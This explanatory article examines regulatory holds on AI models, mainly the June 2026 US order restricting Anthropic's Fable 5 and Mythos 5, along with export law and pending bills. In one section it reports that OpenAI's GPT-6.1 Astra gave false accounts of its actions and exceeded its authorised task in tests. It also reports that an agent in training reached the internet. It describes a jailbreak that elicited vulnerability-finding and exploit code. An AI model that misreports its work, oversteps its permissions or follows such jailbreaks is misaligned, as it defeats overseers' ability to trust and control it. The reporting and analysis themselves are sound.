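# Conditional release of AI models under regulatory holds

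## What is a regulatory hold on an AI model?

A regulatory hold is a temporary official stop or limit on an AI model's release, use or transfer, pending a decision. It may be a formal order or a request that the authority has the legal power to enforce. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the order 18 days later. A release is conditional when the authority lifts the hold in exchange for duties and can reimpose it if those duties are breached.

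A regulatory hold on an AI model is hard to define, largely because "model" can mean a file, a running program or a commercial service, and different companies often control these.

### Weights, copies and safeguards

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) designed its GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, most of which are weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Training has two phases, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Pretraining builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, and post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. The trained weights are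 a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

A copy is one stored or running instance of a model's weights. A holder is any party that has or runs a copy, such as the developer, a cloud company, an agency or a customer. Further training, compression or merging turns a copy into a derivative, which has new weights but keeps most of the original's abilities. Z.AI seems to have done this with GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model while GLM-5.5 was delayed.

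In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights, so an order to secure the weights does not prevent distillation while the model is still answering questions. The Business Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3.

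Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Some are part of the model's weights, because the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Others operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account of the June order, describes classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the reply when a request looks harmful. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Someone who stole only the weights would get the trained refusals but not the classifiers.

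A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours, and thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against all jailbreaks. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), by an outside policy researcher, also calls a jailbreak-proof model unattainable in practice. If that is right, an authority that requires a jailbreak-proof model before lifting a hold will never lift it.

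Safeguards also let a developer make two products from one set of weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations. An order therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights or the product. For four days in late June 2026, listed US organisations could use the model as Mythos 5, but the public could not use it as Fable 5.

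### How a model reaches its users

Most people use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without holding a copy. They send a request over the internet, and a holder's computers send back an answer. The holder may be the developer, through its own website, apps and programming interface, or a cloud company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast version of that later model on Google Cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and on Microsoft's Foundry platform in a form that Anthropic hosts. A regulator who wants the model switched off needs to know who manages each service, a difference that a customer could easily overlook. Many other firms build their own products on these services, and their users may not know which model they are talking to.

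Developers can give partner organisations access to models that the public cannot use. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for defending computer systems. The remaining route is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

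### What an order can stop

An order can stop training, the possession or transfer of weights, the running of the model, or access by certain users. A hypothetical model, Heron, helps to distinguish these. Its US developer, Alder, runs it from Seattle and is already training a successor. A cloud company runs a second copy in Ohio and plans a third in Dublin. A national laboratory keeps a copy on its own computers and is training it further to make a derivative for chemistry. A tax-software firm in Lyon builds on the cloud company's service. One of Alder's engineers in Seattle is a Brazilian citizen.

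| What the order stops | Who has to act | Who carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Alder halts the successor; the laboratory halts its chemistry version, if the order covers derivatives | Every user of Heron, including the firm in Lyon |
| Transfer of weights | The cloud company drops the Dublin copy; Alder ships no new ones | Everyone who uses the existing copies |
| Running the model | Alder, the cloud company and the laboratory each switch off their own copy | Nobody, though the files stay on disk |
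| Access by foreign nationals | All holders sort their users and staff; the Lyon firm and the Brazilian engineer lose Heron | US citizens, if the holders can tell who they are |

An order banning possession of the model would go further than one banning its transfer, because the cloud company and the laboratory would have to delete the copies they already have.

Governments can slow the training of AI models by restricting access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other places. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such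 limits affect large pretraining runs, while measures against distillation affect post-training and have an effect sooner. The rule is not a regulatory hold, because it applies to a class of data centres and does not block a particular model pending a decision. But it shows that an authority can slow the development of a model that does not exist yet, even in a country where the authority has no power over the developer.

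Orders against transferring model weights fit the traditional purpose of export law, which is to control things that cross borders. But they work poorly for frontier AI because, as Reddie points out, the leading US developers typically keep their weights on American servers and sell access worldwide. An order that only barred the transfer of Heron's weights would not affect the firm in Lyon.

A hold that stops a model from running works only if someone can shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers already shut down models voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that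 hosts AI models. An official order to stop running a model needs an exception for reviewers, because they have to run the model to test it.

Access orders can turn out to be the most disruptive holds, although they look the mildest. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export", which is why Alder's Brazilian engineer loses her working tool without leaving Seattle. The June order was an access order. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because, it said, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

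Under a full hold, nobody outside the review may use the model, which is then called a detained model. A partial hold leaves the model open to some users or for some functions, which makes it a restricted model. A hold's scope in practice can differ from its scope on paper. The June order, for example, formally restricted Fable 5 but in effect detained it. That same month, the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This amounts to a partial hold by request. So far, developers have used restriction by function more than regulators have. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose to keep GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

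### Bans, recalls and licences

A regulatory hold, unlike a ban, lasts only until some condition is met. The two can be hard to tell apart when an order arrives. Anthropic complained in June that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. That is an end point, though a strange one, because Anthropic could not bring it closer by changing the model.

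A regulatory hold can withdraw a model that people already use, as a recall does, or it can apply before anyone has used the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. "Recalling" fits what users experienced, but the company only had to close its service, and the weights never moved. Recalling copies that customers hold on their own machines would be much harder.

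A licensing regime requires every developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas a system with only holds lets developers release until the authority intervenes. Transformer argued that the June order had erased this difference and created an arbitrary licensing system that applies after release. The argument has some support because the Commerce Department did impose a licence requirement, but it covered only two named models from one company. Holds could still become a licensing regime in practice, since a developer that has seen a rival lose its main product overnight will ask permission before its next release. Accounts differ on whether this has happened. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models, but a White House official replied that the administration does not approve private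 releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The handling of GPT-5.6 is closer to the first account.

### A developer's own pause

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without being ordered to. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". On November 17 the company released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

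OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, although from the outside the delay looks much like a full hold of seven weeks. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. An authority cannot enforce a promise that a company is free to change. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

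The voluntary pause still had some merit. OpenAI found the fault before any customer had the model, when a government would probably have known nothing about it. Official holds on unreleased models will depend on developers testing honestly and reporting what they find, unless the law places outside testers inside their companies.

Voluntary pauses can also apply to either a model's release or its development, and the press has tended to conflate OpenAI's pauses of each kind. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It separately paused development work after an incident on September 20, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training,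 evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in that incident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet.

Anthropic's newest pause also applies to training. In a November 30 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if security had not improved enough by then (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic itself will decide whether it has. In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model.

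### The course of a hold

A hold on Heron would begin with a *trigger*, such as an accident, a bad test result, or a jailbreak that a customer's security team finds and reports to the government. The authority would then issue an *order*, which must identify the model, the parties bound by the order, and what they must stop doing. A good order also states what would end the hold.

*Compliance* may have to follow within hours. The letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Each holder has to turn the legal wording into technical changes, and a partial hold can become a full one at this stage, as happened in June.

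During the *review*, testers try to reproduce the jailbreak and measure how much it helps an attacker. If weaker models that anyone can use give the same help, the case for keeping Heron on hold is weak. Anthropic made a similar argument in June. The testers also test any fix Alder offers. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and new safeguards.

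Alder and the authority next agree on the *conditions*, such as a better filter, a shorter list of customers, regular reports or a sum of money at risk. *Release* can then happen all at once or in steps. For example, the laboratory might get Heron back first, American companies a week later and Lyon last.

The stage after release is *supervision*, in which somebody has to check that Alder does what it promised and that the cloud company and the laboratory have also installed the new filter. If Alder breaks a condition, the authority can impose a *renewed hold* for that reason alone, without proof of a new danger.

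The June case is unclear on this point. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic has published a list of commitments, such as early access for government testers and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The list includes no penalty for breaking them.

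## What happened when the US government held Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and the US Commerce Department restricted both that Friday. The department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations on June 26 and withdrew the order on June 30. Anthropic and the department agree on these dates but disagree about how dangerous the models were and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with the danger before the order.

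### The two models

Press reports often use "Mythos" for two different models. Anthropic announced the older one, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and thought it was too good at finding software security holes for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The dispute was about Fable 5 and the June model, Mythos 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks the strict limits on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic relied more on choosing who could use it.

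In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks after the fact. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

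If that account is right, the government had already examined the model's safeguards when it ordered the restriction three days after launch. Anthropic did not say which US agency took part or what the agency concluded, so the testing does not amount to official approval.

### From release to shutdown

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the user essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix whatever was wrong with it. Requests like this are hard for a classifier to judge because attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first.

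Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the company's concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies had also given warnings.

Unnamed officials are the main source for what happened next. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reporting, describes a series of calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and believed they had "proof". They urged Amodei to take the model down voluntarily and work with the government on the flaws. He asked for more time and information and did not commit to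 withdrawing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination in the world or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and explained how to apply.

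Reporters who saw the letter disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. According to News Times, he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick stated the kind of risk that the export rules require him to find but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out. Anthropic could not have told from the letter what it had to fix.

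According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the often-repeated claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply comes from a customer's court complaint. A 90-minute limit would have put the deadline at about 6:50 pm. Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night because it could not check users' nationality, and it left its other models running. US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, even someone who lives in Ohio and works for an American firm, so Anthropic could not have used internet addresses to identify the people the order covered.

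Lutnick may have expected the shutdown. According to a reporter's post copied on Backlist, Amodei told him after learning of the ban on foreign use, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange took place as reported, the order was meant to shut down Fable 5, and the nationality rule was a way to do it. This would fit the administration's earlier request to pull the model rather than screen its users. But the evidence is one reporter's account of a private conversation, and the letter's wording is consistent with a narrower aim.

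### The two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks gave the fullest version of the administration's case. Axios described him at the time as the White House's chief AI adviser, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls him its former AI czar. CNN reported the government's view of the flaw, as Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, relates. The two sides gave these accounts:

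| Disputed point | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The "operability of a cyber weapon", in Sacks's words, quoted by Rozenshtein; Mythos-level abilities, according to Gold | A few minor vulnerabilities that were already known |
| Whether the danger was new | Serious enough to justify withdrawing the model | Weaker and rival models could do the same |
| What happened before the order | The government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused | The government gave only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
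| Why the order came | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | A misunderstanding, and a disproportionate response |

Anthropic's best evidence on the first two points is a comparison it published on June 30, in which it gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic tested at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, and all of them could produce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

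Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its main product back, but outsiders reached similar conclusions about the danger. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that the abilities described in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reported that more than 100 experts signed an open letter against the order, arguing that the models were not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities and that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders.

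The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not what a more determined attacker would have got. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks, which would open up the model's full abilities, were imminent. Anthropic has conceded part of this argument. It called the behaviour a "borderline case" that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, and it expects someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. An official who saw one bypass within days of launch could reasonably have wondered how many others there were.

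But a general fear of future jailbreaks applies to every capable model with safeguards, so it does not explain why the government singled out one company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. On the available evidence, the jailbreak was narrow, as Anthropic claimed, and the administration has not shown publicly that the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

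The evidence on the alleged refusal is less favourable to Anthropic. Officials told Axios on the night of the order that they had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico for the same point. Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention such a request. So it is likely that the government asked first and Amodei did not agree.

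Whether Amodei also refused to fix the model is a separate question. According to Coinlive, Sacks said that Anthropic had called the flaw "not serious" and had turned down a request to repair it or take the model offline. The Executive Brief reported that Amodei asked for more time and information, which could be a description of the same calls. A company that had heard only verbal evidence might see this as a normal request, while officials who thought they had proof might see it as stalling. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official later said that the company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust. The two sides were already on bad terms. In March, the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance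 or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued.

The order may have had a second reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor later reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. These suspicions may have been about April's Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the order came.

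If true, the claim about Chinese access would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public some of what Mythos 5's users already have. That is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but not to take Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had already chosen to trust. Concern about which organisations those were would be a reason to withdraw Mythos 5. However, the claim comes from anonymous sources, and the administration did not make it the centre of its public case.

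### Amazon's part in the case

Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells access to its models through AWS, and is a partner in Project Glasswing. Sacks called the source a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon.

These ties make the report more credible in one respect. Amazon had less reason to exaggerate than a rival with no stake in Anthropic, because it stood to lose money if the government shut down a model it had invested in and was selling. But a cloud company might also be cautious, because its reputation could suffer if attackers misused a model on its servers. Neither motive shows how serious the flaw was.

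Amazon continued to work with Anthropic after the order. The two companies reviewed the report with the government, and Amazon later joined Microsoft, Google and others in helping Anthropic draft a common scale for rating jailbreak severity. One company could thus help bring about the hold, lose business from it and then help design the rules for the next one. Most future holds on frontier models will involve similar overlapping roles, because very few companies have both the skill to test these models and the computers to run them.

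### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online almost every day after the order, and in person at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 18, sources told GMT8 Press (2026) that the company's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation and quicker work on security risks. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, helped lead the talks. Lutnick had addressed the order to Amodei, but addressed both letters relaxing it to Brown.

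On June 18, six days into the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives who follow AI closely sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked what technical tests lay behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, what criteria the department would use to lift the order, and who would decide. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

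Customers had even less influence. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the company argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Whether it did depends on how far export law reaches. The government withdrew the order a week after the company sued.

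### Why Mythos 5 came back first

In his second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in Annex A. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. According to Semafor, the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

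Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations he had not listed and all users of Fable 5 remained under the June 12 order. OpenAI began a staggered release of GPT-5.6 on the same day.

The government released Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Lutnick did not explain the order in the passages that reporters have quoted, but the differences between the two products suggest a reason. Fable 5 was for anonymous members of the public, and its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed. Anthropic needed to build and test a fix before it could return. Mythos 5's safety depended mainly on who had access, which officials could settle by drawing up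 a list. An organization on that list, such as a power company, would not need to jailbreak Mythos 5 because the model already answers its security questions.

An official had told Axios that the goal was to strengthen the government's own security first. The sequence also served that goal, because Mythos 5 went to federal agencies and infrastructure companies. Bove points out that Anthropic had used the same order, releasing Mythos to a select group in the spring and Fable to the public in June.

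The exemption for Anthropic's staff corrected a flaw in the original order. Rozenshtein had warned that barring foreign employees could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the model from using it. The June 12 letter had no exception for them, and they waited two weeks for one.

### The June 30 release

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls in a third letter. A Hacker News commenter posted what appears to be the full text, copied from a post on X. The copy is unofficial, but its key sentences match those quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), whose Reuters report drew on the letter, and by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

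In the copied text of the letter, Anthropic has agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". The law firm Spencer Fane also has "detect" in its analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote the letter that Bloomberg viewed as having "deter" instead. Detecting risks would mean looking for jailbreaks and misuse, while deterring them would mean discouraging attackers. "Detect" makes better sense next to "address", but only an official copy would settle which word is correct. Both versions are too vague for Anthropic to know how much testing or monitoring would be enough.

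According to the letter, Anthropic also agreed to work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform the government of any malicious activity. The commitment on future models is the most far-reaching, because it extends a dispute over two products to everything Anthropic releases later. Lutnick did not define malicious activity or set a deadline for reporting it.

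Lutnick also posted on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was awkward because the administration's executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. In the first letter, Lutnick had told Anthropic to apply for licences, but the models came back because he first exempted some users and then dropped the requirement altogether.

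Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1 through its own website and programming tools, and said the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Access to Mythos 5 remained more limited. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access to its other partners in Project Glasswing, at home and abroad.

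### What Anthropic gave in return

The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's post, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

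That figure measures success against one known technique, so it shows little about jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the change to make this worse. The jailbreak had mostly produced routine defensive work, and the fix made the model less useful for that work.

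CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the finding is awkward for the administration, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick issued the order.

In its post of June 30, Anthropic also published commitments that go beyond the three in Lutnick's letter:

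- Government partners get early access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's own technical staff will work beside the testers.
- When Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it notifies the government and shares the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.
- The government sees Anthropic's reports on threats before publication, and the company takes part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
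- Anthropic sets aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It works with officials and other developers on a shared security standard, which would be voluntary.

Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years. It also set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

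None of these undertakings appears to be legally binding in itself. The June 12 order was binding and carried penalties while it lasted, although Legion disputed its legality. The limits in Annex A were also binding, because supplying Mythos 5 to an unlisted foreign user would still have required a licence. The June 30 letter removed the licence requirement without imposing another legal duty. In it, Lutnick states what Anthropic had agreed to do but sets no fine for failing to do it. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so an unpublished agreement with firmer duties could exist.

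Anthropic does face the threat of a new order. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". A change in circumstances would be enough, so the department would not have to prove a breach. Spencer Fane adds that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for 18 days, so the threat gives it a strong reason to cooperate. But it gives Anthropic little guidance on how to avoid another order, and it gives the public no way to check whether the company is keeping its commitments.

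The arrangement is loose. Lutnick's letter did not mention the classifier, which was the main technical fix, or CAISI's tests. If Anthropic later weakened the classifier because too many programmers complained, the department could argue that the company had stopped addressing security risks. Anthropic could correctly reply, based on the published text, that it had not promised any particular filter or blocking rate.

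## Which US laws can stop a model, and which bills would add to them?

Congress has never passed a law specifically to stop an AI model. In June the Commerce Department used export law to control access to a model for the first time, according to Rozenshtein. It is doubtful that the law covers people who only use a model. Several bills before Congress would give officials a power designed for stopping models.

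### The letter and its legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. To impose a new licence requirement, the bureau would normally have to publish a rule and invite comments on it, but an is-informed letter lets it impose one on a single company immediately and in confidence. The bureau had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

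Lutnick cited two provisions in his June letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, deals with exports that would serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this an odd choice, because the letter covered foreign persons of every nationality. Commerce could reply that a customer anywhere might pass access on to a Chinese military user, but people can pass on almost any product, so this reasoning would extend a rule about a few countries to all of them.

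The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the regulations. It allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which fits a temporary order against a new kind of model better than the first provision does. Both provisions control exports, so Commerce can rely on either one only if Anthropic was exporting something.

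### Is using a model an export?

Export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods. Model weights are the clearest case, since sending them to a server in Dublin looks like an export. The government's control list has no entry for weights, but the letter was a way to require a licence anyway.

But Anthropic's customers received only the model's answers, never its weights. The deemed-export rule applies to foreign persons inside the United States only if the company releases technology or source code to them. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item or having potential access is not necessarily enough. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. By these standards, someone who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet has used the technology without receiving it.

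Serving customers abroad raises a similar problem. Lutnick's letter also barred Anthropic from sending or taking the models out of the country, but answering a question from a customer abroad does not move the weights. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet.

For Heron, the hypothetical model whose developer is Alder, the two legal analyses point to these results:

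| Person | What the person receives | Does current export law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Dublin that gets its own copy | The weights | Probably |
| Alder's Brazilian engineer in Seattle, if she works directly with the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| The same engineer, if she only sends prompts | Answers | Doubtful |
| The tax-software firm in Lyon, or a foreign customer living in Ohio | Answers | Doubtful |

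Commerce's authority was therefore strongest over Anthropic's own foreign researchers and weakest over the public, whose access the administration most wanted to cut.

Anthropic might also have used an exception in section 734.7 of the regulations, which excludes software that a company has already disseminated widely. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defense and links it to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. One weakness is that Anthropic had given the public wide access to Fable 5 but had not published the software. The company would also find it awkward to claim both that customers never received the model and that it had already distributed the model to them. The exception would do little for Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. It fits an open-weight model much better, because anyone can download the weights. Once published, such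 a model would probably be the hardest for Commerce to restrict under export law.

### Commerce's best case

Distillation gives Commerce its best argument that access amounts to release, because a company that sells access to a model may also be transferring some of what the weights contain. Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese developers support this argument.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An engineer can, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of laborious extraction should not make model access a release either.

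The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but imperfect, because reverse engineering aims to recover the program itself, whereas distillation copies abilities into a different model. Developers take distillation seriously enough to monitor for it, and a court might accept that a customer who sends millions of suspicious prompts is extracting technology. Even then, the reasoning would support requiring a licence for bulk use, but not cutting off an employee who asks for help with a few lines of code.

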